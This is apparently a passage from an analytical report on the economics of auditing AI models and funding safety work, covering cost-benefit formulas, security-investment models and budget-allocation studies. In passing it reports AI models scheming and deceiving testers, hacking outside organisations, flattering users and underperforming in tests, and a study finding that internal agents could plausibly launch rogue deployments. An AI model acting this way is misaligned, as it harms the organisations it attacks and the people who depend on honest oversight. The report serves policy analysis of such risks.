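Outside testers have had the clearest effect when they found a specific fault that a developer could repair. In September 2025 OpenAI said the American government's testing centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who exploited them could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

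In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests, so Apollo's advice may not have caused the change.

Several more recent cases involved no auditor at all. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists some of them:

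| Company | What happened in 2026 | Who raised the problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic | Disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations | Its own staff, who reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Google | Disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies four months earlier | The Wall Street Journal, which asked about it |
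| OpenAI | Halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own researchers |

An auditor would have needed extensive access to find the three hacks in Anthropic's case. If each hack occurred in a single test run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only a 2 percent chance of finding at least one. To have a 50 percent chance, the auditor would have had to read about 29,000 runs. Outsiders can look for such rare events only if the company gives them complete records and enough computing power to search them.

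Testing can cause harm. While the security firm Irregular was testing Meta's Muse model, the model hacked another company, because a set-up mistake had given it internet access. A fair estimate of audits' benefits would subtract such damage.

### A warning that OpenAI overruled

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the standard test results looked good and users in a trial liked the update. The updated model flattered people excessively and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

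The testers had only an impression to set against the managers' favourable numbers. Audits can run into the same difficulty, since some of the most important findings are judgments that nobody can reduce to a score. OpenAI later promised that such concerns could block a launch even when the numbers looked good. Its decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, although the danger was also more obvious by then.

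Nobody can calculate from cases like these how often companies ignore warnings. The public usually learns of an overruled warning only if the product fails, the company admits it or an employee speaks out. Companies have more reason to publicise a problem they fixed than a warning they ignored, so the known cases probably make checks look more effective than they are.

### The conditions that made a difference

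The Gujarat experiment and the reviews of American companies differ in who controlled the audit and who had to respond to it:

| Audit | Who chose the auditor | Who paid | What the auditor could see | Who could act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant, on dates agreed in advance | A regulator that distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, by lottery | A central fund | The same, with surprise repeat visits | The same regulator, with better reports |
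| Section 404 | The company | The company | Its financial controls | Managers, investors and regulators |
| New York City | The employer | The employer | Usually not the program's inner workings | Job applicants, who could apply elsewhere |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Internal data and selected staff | Anthropic |

Strong enforcement powers and reliable reports seem to be worth much more together than separately. In Gujarat, the regulator could shut a plant down under either set of rules, but that power had less effect while the reports were unreliable. Plants cut their pollution once the reports improved. For its review, METR had good information and took no payment from Anthropic, but nobody outside the company had to act on the findings.

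METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. The finding is serious, but here too METR has no power to make the companies respond.

The effect of who pays the auditor is less clear. Companies pay their own financial auditors, yet section 404 seems to have made accounts more cautious, perhaps because auditors face inspections and lawsuits. In Gujarat, plants paid auditors directly under a system with few effective checks, which led to widespread false reporting. Payment by the client is probably most harmful when nobody repeats the auditor's work.

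### How far the evidence applies to AI

A pollution reading is much easier to verify than a judgment about an AI model. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, which can be checked against a legal limit. By contrast, METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 on the same data, and METR's staff disagreed. Factories can run their filters just for an audit, much as a model can behave better when it recognises a test, but surprise visits largely solve that problem for factories.

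Other parts of an AI audit are more like the Gujarat readings because a second team can check them. That team can repeat a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, confirm that customers use the version the auditors examined, or look up who approved a release. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence about these checks than about an auditor's overall opinion of whether a model is safe.

Secrecy is a larger problem in AI, because a full audit report could help competitors. But Gujarat's regulator didn't depend on public versions, because auditors sent it their findings. A government could likewise receive METR's full report of about 100 pages, if it had staff who could understand it and keep it secret.

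Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy for AI because it needs several auditors who can do the same job. The Gujarat sample had 34 to 42 audit firms working each year, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Each new auditor must also learn how the company works, which takes up the company's engineers' time.

There are also too few AI companies for a similar experiment. Suppose a lottery required audits at three of the six companies that signed the White House accord. Even if the audits had no effect, those three would be the three safest companies one time in 20. Catastrophes, the outcome that matters most, are too rare to compare.

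Repeating a random share of the auditors' tests would be more practical. If each of the six companies released three models a year, a second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the 18 reviews without warning. At the published guess of $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit, this would cost about $1 million to $2 million a year. Within a few years, the repeated tests would show whether the auditors' results could be trusted, but not whether anyone acted on them.

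## How a company can compare an audit with other uses of its budget

In an example with invented numbers, a company is about to release a model with a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cost the company $2 billion. An audit finds such a flaw 60 percent of the time, and managers act on 80 percent of findings by repairing the model at negligible cost. The auditors charge $10 million, and each day the audit delays the release costs another $5 million.

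Without an audit, the expected loss is 5 percent of $2 billion, or $100 million. The audit prevents the loss only if it finds the flaw and managers then act, which happens 48 percent of the time. It is therefore worth $48 million. In symbols, its worth is

p × d × a × H,

where p is the chance of a flaw, d the chance that the audit finds it, a the chance that managers act and H the harm. A seven-day audit costs $45 million, so the company comes out $3 million ahead. A fourteen-day audit costs $80 million and loses $32 million. The company breaks even at just over seven and a half days.

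To compare this audit with other spending, the company could work out each option's cost per unit of risk removed, or the value of the information the audit provides. It could also use a model that economists developed for computer security, or reserve a fixed share of its budget for safety before making any comparison.

### Cost per unit of risk removed

The simplest method divides the cost of a measure by the fall in risk:

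cost per point = C / (p₀ − p₁),

where C is the cost and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the harm before and after. The seven-day audit lowers the chance of an uncorrected flaw from 5 to 2.6 percent, which works out at $18.75 million per percentage point. Suppose an alignment project costing $40 million would halve the chance of a flaw. It would remove 2.5 points at $16 million each. One point off the chance of a $2 billion loss is worth $20 million, so both options pay on their own, and the project is the better buy.

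To compare options that prevent different kinds of harm, a company needs a common unit, usually money. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (Huwyler, 2025) uses the annual loss expectancy, the cost of one incident multiplied by the number expected in a year. Subtracting the annual loss expectancy with a measure in place from the one without it gives the value of the risk removed. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes a related ratio, the return on security investment, which requires the same estimate of yearly losses.

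The company has to recalculate the ranking after every purchase, because each purchase changes the value of the remaining options. Once the alignment project has halved the risk, the seven-day audit removes only 1.2 points, at $37.5 million per point, and is no longer worth the cost.

A single figure also doesn't show how uncertain the estimates are. Huwyler recommends Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of possible values for each uncertain number and reports the spread of results. For example, if the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 9 percent, the audit is worth $9.6 million, $48 million or $86.4 million. The average is still $48 million, but in one case out of three the audit costs several times what it is worth. The spread is useful to managers, though the three percentages are also guesses.

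### The value of information

An audit report doesn't remove a flaw. It helps managers decide whether to release, repair or withhold a model, so its value is the improvement in that decision:

value = E[maxₓ E(U | x, r)] − maxₓ E(U | x).

Here x is the decision, r is the audit report, U is the company's payoff, and E is an average over what might happen. The first term is the average payoff when managers choose after reading the report, and the second is the best average payoff they can get without it.

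The formula assumes that managers always make the best choice. If they did, the audit in the example would be worth $60 million, but the findings they ignore reduce that by $12 million. In the extreme case, information that won't change the decision has no value, according to *Value-of-Information*, a Stanford teaching note. A seven-day audit is justified only if managers act on at least 75 percent of its findings, and companies have a mixed record of acting on audit findings.

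The same note points out that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off. That holds for someone who can keep the information private or ignore it, but a company may be worse off if a court later sees an audit report that its managers disregarded.

The chance that the audit finds the flaw is especially hard to estimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current tests don't reliably show what models can do or how they tend to behave, and models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere. If the true detection rate is 55 percent instead of 60, the audit is worth $44 million and the seven-day version loses money.

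A company can lower the cost of an audit by testing in stages. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) proposes this for the EU, where the law forbids regulators to impose burdens out of proportion to their purpose. Testing would start with cheap tests that are informative when a model fails. One of the paper's examples, HonestCyberEval, directs a model to the code that contains a security hole. A model that can't exploit the hole even then is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success proves little, so models that pass would go on to BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers many more security holes and appears to cost the most.

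Suppose a $1 million screening test causes no delay, clears 70 percent of models and never clears a flawed one. The company needs the fourteen-day audit for only the other 30 percent, so the two steps cost $25 million on average. They are still worth $48 million, so the company gains $23 million, whereas it lost $32 million with the audit alone. But if the test clears half of the flawed models, the two steps are worth only $24 million and cost $23 million on average, so the company gains almost nothing.

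Mougan and colleagues call it an open challenge to weigh what a test reveals against its burden, partly because one test may reveal more about one aspect of a risk and less about another. They don't offer a formula for doing so.

### When research makes an audit worth less, or more

The alignment project and the audit are substitutes, since having one reduces the value of the other. If the project goes ahead first, the chance of a flaw falls to 2.5 percent and the audit's value falls from $48 million to $24 million, so even a three-day audit would lose money. The project is worth $50 million alone but only $26 million if the company already has the audit, because the audit would catch some of the same flaws.

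A different project can have the opposite effect. Suppose the flaw could be any of five kinds, all equally likely, and researchers have time to repair only one kind. Managers won't withhold the model because its sales are worth more than $2 billion, so a finding is useless without a repair. If researchers have to guess, they pick the right kind one time in five, which makes the project worth $20 million.

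If the company adds an audit that identifies the kind of flaw, the project's value rises to $56 million. In 48 percent of the cases where a flaw exists, the audit finds it and managers approve the right repair. When the audit finds nothing, the researchers still guess, and this catches another 8 percent. The audit and the project are complements because each raises the value of the other.

| Value before costs | Audit alone | Project alone | Both |
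|---|---|---|---|
| The project makes flaws rarer | $48 million | $50 million | $74 million |
| The project can repair one kind of flaw in five | Nothing | $20 million | $56 million |

A company that assesses each proposal separately will get both cases wrong. In the first case, it will expect $98 million from two proposals that together deliver $74 million. In the second, it will reject the audit as worthless, even though an audit lasting up to five days would add more than it costs.

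Spending on controls can also raise the value of capability research. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. More capable systems are more productive, but firms often give them more data and authority, so a break-in does more damage. When potential losses are large and controls are weak, a more capable system can lead the firm to use AI less. Controls that limit the damage make wider use worthwhile again. The paper studies restrictions on what an AI system can access, not audits, and its result depends on more capable systems getting more authority. The surveys Choi cites are consistent with that assumption but don't establish it.

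### The Gordon-Loeb model

Computer security has the same basic problem as AI safety, because a firm pays now to make an uncertain loss less likely. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The net benefit of spending z is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security, and S(z, v) is the chance after the firm spends z on it. L is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, so vL is the expected loss without that spending. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

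The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves,

S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1),

where α and β measure how effective the spending is. For both families, they proved that the best amount is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. This is a ceiling, and the best amount is often much lower. With the first curve and β equal to 1, it never exceeds 25 percent.

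In the AI example, the expected loss is $100 million, so the ceiling is $36.8 million. If safety spending reduces risk along the first curve, with β equal to 1, and the first $10 million would halve the risk, the company should spend about $21.6 million. Beyond that, each additional dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the ceiling to any curve on which each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let z\* be the best spending, S\* the chance that remains, and u the ratio z\*/(S\*L). For a curve of this kind, vL is at least S\*L × eᵘ. It follows that

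z\* = u × S\*L ≤ u × e⁻ᵘ × vL.

The maximum of u × e⁻ᵘ is 1/e, which gives the 37 percent. Such curves are plausible when a firm can choose from many independent safeguards and buys the most effective first.

The ceiling does not hold for every curve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considered cases where a large enough budget removes the threat entirely, so that each of the last dollars removes a larger percentage of the remaining threat than the one before. The best level of spending can then approach 50 percent of the expected loss, or nearly 100 percent under a looser condition on the curve's smoothness.

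The ceiling also depends on several other conditions:

- The firm has no new fixed costs and can increase its spending in small steps.
- It cares only about average results, and no possible loss is catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude the protection of national assets.
- It finds the best safeguards for any given budget, an assumption that *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* singles out.
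- Attackers don't respond. In the model in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), where they do, a defender may sensibly spend as much as the entire potential loss.

The audit in the example violates the first condition because the company can't buy a tenth of the audit and get the most useful tenth of the findings. At seven days, the audit costs $45 million, which is above the $36.8 million ceiling, yet it still gains the company $3 million. Gordon and Loeb note that fixed costs raise the ceiling by the amount of those costs. If the $10 million fee counts as fixed, the ceiling rises to $46.8 million, which is more than the audit costs.

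*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) turns the model into four steps: estimate the loss from each possible breach, estimate its probability, multiply the two to get the expected loss, and increase spending by $1 million at a time until the next million would reduce the expected loss by less than $1 million. In one case from its worked example, a breach would cost $100 million and has a 20 percent chance of happening. The first million cuts the expected loss from $20 million to $10 million, and the second cuts it to $6.7 million. The fourth saves exactly $1 million, so the firm stops after spending it.

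The steps are easy to follow if the company knows the curve, but its shape is assumed in that example. Willemson saw no reason to think that Gordon and Loeb's curves match any real case, and nobody has measured how much AI risk the first or the tenth million dollars of auditing removes. The model is therefore more useful for testing a budget than for setting one. For example, a safety team that asks for a budget equal to 80 percent of the expected loss should be able to explain which of the model's conditions does not hold.

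Another of Gordon and Loeb's results fits AI less well. With their second curve, a firm should spend the most on protecting moderately vulnerable information and nothing on information that is almost certain to leak, because protecting it costs too much. But an AI company can also choose not to release a model it can't make safe, an option the formula omits.

### Fixed minimum shares for safety

A company can avoid most of these estimates by deciding in advance that safety will get at least a fixed share of the budget:

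x ≥ s × B,

where x is safety spending, s the share and B the budget. This requires only a budget and a definition of safety work. Proposals for a quarter of computing power or a third of research spending are rules of this kind.

A minimum that raises a company's safety spending must waste some money by the company's own estimates, because the last safety dollar adds less than it would elsewhere. The company accepts this waste as protection against having underestimated the risk. For example, on the curve where the first $10 million halves the risk, a company with a $1 billion budget might set a 5 percent minimum, or $50 million, instead of spending the $21.6 million it thinks best. If the expected loss is $100 million, as the company estimates, the minimum costs it about $13 million. If the expected loss is $400 million, the minimum saves it about $31 million. The minimum is therefore worth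 setting if the company thinks there is more than about a 30 percent chance that the higher figure is right.

However, a spending share doesn't measure safety. Managers can relabel other work as safety, and OpenAI's 20 percent promise showed that a pledge tied to an old budget matters less as the company grows. The rule also doesn't settle whether to fund audits or research. With $50 million, the company could pay for the seven-day audit or the $40 million alignment project, but not both.

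Firms may do only the minimum that a rating system requires. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, extended the Gordon-Loeb model to a Japanese plan for rating companies' computer security. Firms can declare that they meet the lowest level, three stars, if a security expert confirms it, but they need an outside certifier for four. In the model, firms join at three stars to avoid losing contracts and go higher only if that brings in more business. Generous subsidies for the lowest level can weaken the incentive to reach the next one, which the researchers call a "checkbox compliance trap". This finding comes from simulations rather than data on how Japanese firms behave.

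Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, is more favourable to a minimum. In Tsoy's economic model, an AI provider sells access to competing businesses and may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive all of the gain. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. Its minimum applies to how safe an AI model must be, which is harder to measure than a share of a budget but also harder to satisfy by relabelling spending.

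### What the sum leaves out

The seven-day audit gains only $3 million, so leaving out even a small cost can reverse the decision. If ten senior researchers spent a month helping the auditors, their time would be worth $3 million at the earlier shadow price of $300,000 per researcher per month, which would cancel the gain.

False alarms have a similar effect. Suppose the audit wrongly reports a flaw in 10 percent of sound models, and managers respond to each false report by delaying the release another ten days. This costs $3.8 million on average, which turns the gain into a loss of $800,000. Cautious auditors may raise more false alarms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recognises that cautious assumptions are one way to deal with uncertainty, but warns that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

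The calculation also leaves out some of the audit's value, because the $2 billion covers only the company's own loss. If the flaw would cost outsiders another $2 billion, the audit is worth $96 million to the company and outsiders combined, and even the fourteen-day version may be justified. A complete calculation would also include what customers lose by waiting for the model.

Averages also understate the importance of losses that could ruin the company. Suppose the company is worth $2.5 billion and the flaw would leave it with $500 million. If its owners care more about percentage changes in their wealth than dollar amounts, and have logarithmic utility, they should pay up to about $85 million for the audit, rather than $48 million. They would then buy the fourteen-day audit, which earlier looked like a clear mistake.

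Decision analysts call this maximum the buying price of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* contrasts it with the gain in expected utility, and advises against using that gain to compare information about different decisions when attitudes to risk matter. Neither measure helps much with human extinction, because no sum of money represents the loss.

The people who supply the estimates often have a stake in the result. The seven-day audit is worth its cost only if the chance of a flaw is above about 4.7 percent, and the threshold for the fourteen-day audit is about 8.3 percent. A product manager who wants to launch can estimate 4 percent, a safety manager who wants more time can estimate 9 percent, and nobody can prove either of them wrong. Gordon and Loeb note that their model omits a similar conflict between senior managers and the head of information security.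 A company can reduce the problem by recording its estimates before anyone calculates the result, and by getting some of them from people with nothing to gain from the launch.

### Published returns on AI governance spending

A few researchers have tried to calculate the return on this spending directly. In *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023) propose subtracting the investment from the discounted value of all returns, then dividing the result by the investment. They count three kinds of return: money earned or saved, a better reputation, and new abilities the company can use later.

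In an example from Bevilacqua and colleagues, a company with $100 million in revenue spends $1 million on a system for managing AI risks and so avoids a $6 million fine the next year. The fine is 6 percent of revenue, a rate taken from the AI Act as first proposed. After discounting, avoiding the fine is worth $5.4 million, so the return is 440 percent.

That figure assumes that the company would certainly be fined $6 million without the system and that the system would certainly prevent the fine. If the chance of the fine without the system were only 10 percent, the return would be minus 46 percent. The chance has to be above about 19 percent for the system to pay for itself through avoided fines alone. Bevilacqua and colleagues call the example oversimplified and acknowledge that their framework "is not backed by data".

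Their later figures also show a problem with percentage returns. Favourable press coverage raises the return to 485 percent. The company then spends another $300,000 to use the system for software testing, which saves $450,000 after discounting. The total gain rises from $4.85 million to $5 million, but the return falls to 385 percent because the investment is larger. A manager who ranked options by percentage would reject the software testing and miss the extra $150,000.

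*On the ROI of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (Domin, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach for business readers. IBM's public *ROI in AI Ethics Framework Calculator v0.8.5* comes with a warning that a full assessment should include more than the returns it can quantify. A company that uses the calculator still has to supply the probabilities.

The largest dataset is a survey of 915 executives, published in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine*. Companies in the top quarter by share of AI budget spent on ethics reported operating profits from AI about 30 percent higher, on average over two years, than those in the bottom quarter. According to the report, ethics spending explains only a modest part of the benefits, and the link probably reflects how experienced a company is with AI. Companies that are good at using AI may have more money for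 ethics. The executives estimated their companies' profits themselves, and IBM sells AI governance services. The survey doesn't isolate the effect of outside audits, and it covers businesses in general, whose risks differ greatly from those of a frontier developer.

Companies may not base these decisions on calculation. For *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments*, Ganapini, Berente and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 managers, who justified governance spending in two ways. Some said it was the right thing to do, but often had no clear plan for it. Others cited compliance, lower risk or market value. They tended to act, but favoured quick, measurable results. An audit whose main benefit is preventing a disaster would be hard to justify to this second group.

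## What economic models say about the right split

Comparing one audit with one research project takes the rest of a company's budget as given, but economists have also modelled the budget itself. Some study how much a country should spend on AI safety, some how a laboratory should divide its computing power, and some how competition pushes companies away from the best division. Most of these models value safety research rather than audits, so they apply only indirectly to decisions about audits.

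### What a country should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the US response to Covid-19 as a benchmark. During the pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP to limit deaths from a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones reasons that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

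American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is nearly 6 percent of GDP a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, but real spending would remove only part of it.

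Jones therefore includes how well the spending works. If s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, then

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the risk of extinction and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. With deliberately low values for the other two, the calculation is

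0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The full model gives a much higher figure, 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes a 1 percent risk, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. None of these figures includes benefits to future generations. According to Gilson (2026), 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones thinks the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

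The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The formula appears to understate the cost about tenfold because it compares ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. With the full cost included, the main assumptions justify no spending. Even spending a whole year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk, worth $25,000. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high as well.

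The case for spending more than today still holds after this correction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, spending the same year's GDP would remove 1.25 percentage points of risk, worth $125,000 per person, and would pay for itself. In the short calculation, 1.8 percent of GDP spread over ten years is still 0.18 percent a year, or about $56 billion. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million.

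A commenter on that post objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of $10 million. The $5,000 is what it costs to prevent a death, while the $10 million is what a country will pay to prevent one. But the objection still applies for a donor who counts all lives equally. If $310 billion lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at nearly $390,000 each.

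For someone choosing between audits and research, the larger problem is that Jones uses one number for the effectiveness of all safety spending, so the model can support a larger total but doesn't help divide it. With about 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each, the $3.2 million audit from the earlier example is worth buying if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The same is true of a $3.2 million research grant, and nobody can measure an effect that small for either.

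### Dividing one laboratory's computing power

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Gan studies a related question inside a single laboratory. The laboratory's supply of chips is fixed at any moment, so extra computing power for safety must come from either its customers or its capability research.

The model begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory starts from the split given earlier, with 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

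All the risks in the model are assumptions. Gan takes two of them from an example by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent with regulation. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by the same amount. He also tries a starting risk of 25 percent.

Danger comes both from running a powerful model and from training a stronger one. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both. A year of this research at the 5 percent share cuts all later danger by about 64 percent. Half of the learning comes from the models a company already runs and needs no chips set aside. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so tripling the share speeds up learning by only a little over a third.

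Suppose the company may reduce the value its customers receive over the 18 months by at most 11.5 percent. Value rises with the square root of customers' computing power, so their share of that power can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent. Moving those 9.8 points to safety raises its share to 14.8 percent. The modelled risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to about 58 percent, and no AI model is delayed.

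Spending more of the safety computing early lowers the risk to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all computing power and is back at 5 percent after about 15 months. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Customers also lose less when chips go to safety early, because the models those chips would have run are weaker.

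| Rule in Gan's model | Research | Safety | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, one change after about 12 months | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers pay, up to eleven changes | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

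A schedule with a single change captures most of the gain from better timing, and its simplicity makes it easier to write into a rule and to check. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the best early schedule lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases it removes about half of the danger that builds up over the period.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

In Gan's model, moving a percentage point of computing power to safety from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than moving it from serving customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives. It also leaves people exposed to each model for longer, but the extra knowledge matters more at the productivity Gan assumes for safety research. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, taking the computing power from customers would remove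 more danger.

Taking compute from research also hurts customers. Each point taken delays the end of the period by about three days, so customers get better models later. They also wait longer for the research chips, which the company could use to serve them once it no longer needs to build stronger models.

That last cost depends on how many of those chips customers could use. Let c be customers' share of computing power after the research is finished. They have 35.2 percent before then, so finishing raises the value they receive by

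√(c / 0.352) − 1.

Taking the extra safety share from research loses less value than taking it from customers when this gain is below 34 percent, that is, when c is below 63.5 percent. If customers could use everything except the 5 percent reserved for safety, finishing would raise the value by 64 percent. Delay would then lose a lot of value, so the extra safety share should come from customers. If customers could use no more than their original 45 percent, perhaps because chips set up for training suit them poorly, finishing would add only 13 percent. The extra share should then come from research, as in the last row of the table, which would delay finishing by about five weeks.

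The 63.5 percent applies only to this example. If a regulator allowed customers to lose more than about 30 percent of the value of their services, each further unit would cost them so much that research would be the cheaper source even if they could later use all the freed chips. Which source is cheaper also depends on how quickly the value of extra computing power falls as customers get more of it, which Gan assumes rather than measures. If it falls faster than the square root implies, research should be the cheaper source more often.

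The answer also depends on how much of its computing power a company already uses for research. The larger that share, the less a one-percentage-point cut slows research. Above about 64 percent, the cut should come from research regardless of how much computing power customers can use later. This threshold is close to the 63.5 percent figure only by coincidence, because it refers to research's current share rather than customers' later use.

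Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra computing power for safety should come from capability research. He adds that the company keeps using chips for research even though customers want more than it can supply. It apparently values additional research more than the revenue it gives up, but part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which a regulator has less reason to count.

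The conclusion is plausible, but the accounts aren't enough to confirm it. The 73 percent figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research alone could be below 64 percent. The comparable figure for 2025 was 62 percent, just below that threshold. Other companies may differ too, since the estimated share of OpenAI's computing spending that went to research and development fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

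### Safety work that makes models stronger

Economists call it a spillover when safety research also advances capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may have this effect. In Gan's model, spillovers matter more than uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

Gan tests rules that a regulator must set before knowing how safety research works, using 13 possible versions of how it works. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chosen rule leaves the risk of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what the regulator could have achieved with full knowledge. When safety work does advance capability, the gap reaches 5.9 points in the main case. Safety work that also speeds up research causes less delay and costs customers less, so the regulator could have required more of it within the same limit.

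Finding out in advance whether spillovers exist would close that gap, while finding out whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.9 points. This is a rare model-based estimate of the value of something an auditor might discover. But Gan assumes the discovery is free and always correct. A real auditor would have to judge whether a year of work on instruction-following made the next model safer, stronger or both, and specialists could easily disagree.

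If the danger continues after the 18 months, the same fixed rule, though well chosen, still leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Why providers may spend too little

The single laboratory in Gan's model does what the regulator tells it, whereas the provider in Tsoy's model chooses its own safety spending. The provider's customers, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot, bear the cost of the chatbot's mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer one. But the provider receives only part of the gain from its safety spending because it negotiates fees with each customer separately.

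In the simplest version, with flat subscription fees and agencies that also do some safety training themselves, the provider's safety training as a fraction of what would be best for the whole industry is

φ^(1/(1 − ρ)),

where φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its general safety training carries over to the agencies' tasks, both between 0 and 1. If each is one half, the provider does a quarter of the best amount. The agencies would be better off paying it jointly to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that agreement.

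Suppose the best amount of training costs $40 million and the provider spends $10 million. A regulator could require the full amount, send auditors to check, and set fines large enough that nobody cheats. The provider would pay the other $30 million and recover only some of it through higher fees. A subsidy would raise both safety and profits. Taxpayers would have to fund it, but the government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

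An audited minimum may also shift safety work from agencies to the provider without making the product safer. In Tsoy's model, agencies add training until their chatbots reach the level of safety they want. If the law makes the provider do more, the agencies do less, and the chatbots end up safer only if the legal minimum exceeds the level the agencies would have reached anyway. A minimum below that level can still save money, because the provider trains one model for everyone, while each agency would have to train its own.

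Tsoy assumes that enforcement is perfect and costs the regulator a fixed administrative sum. Real enforcement can fall far short of this. Most employers in the study of New York's law on hiring software appeared able to avoid the law. The comparison with subsidies is therefore close to the best case for audits. The model doesn't cover catastrophes, where the gap between a provider's gain from safety and everyone else's is probably much wider.

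### Racing when nobody gains from the race

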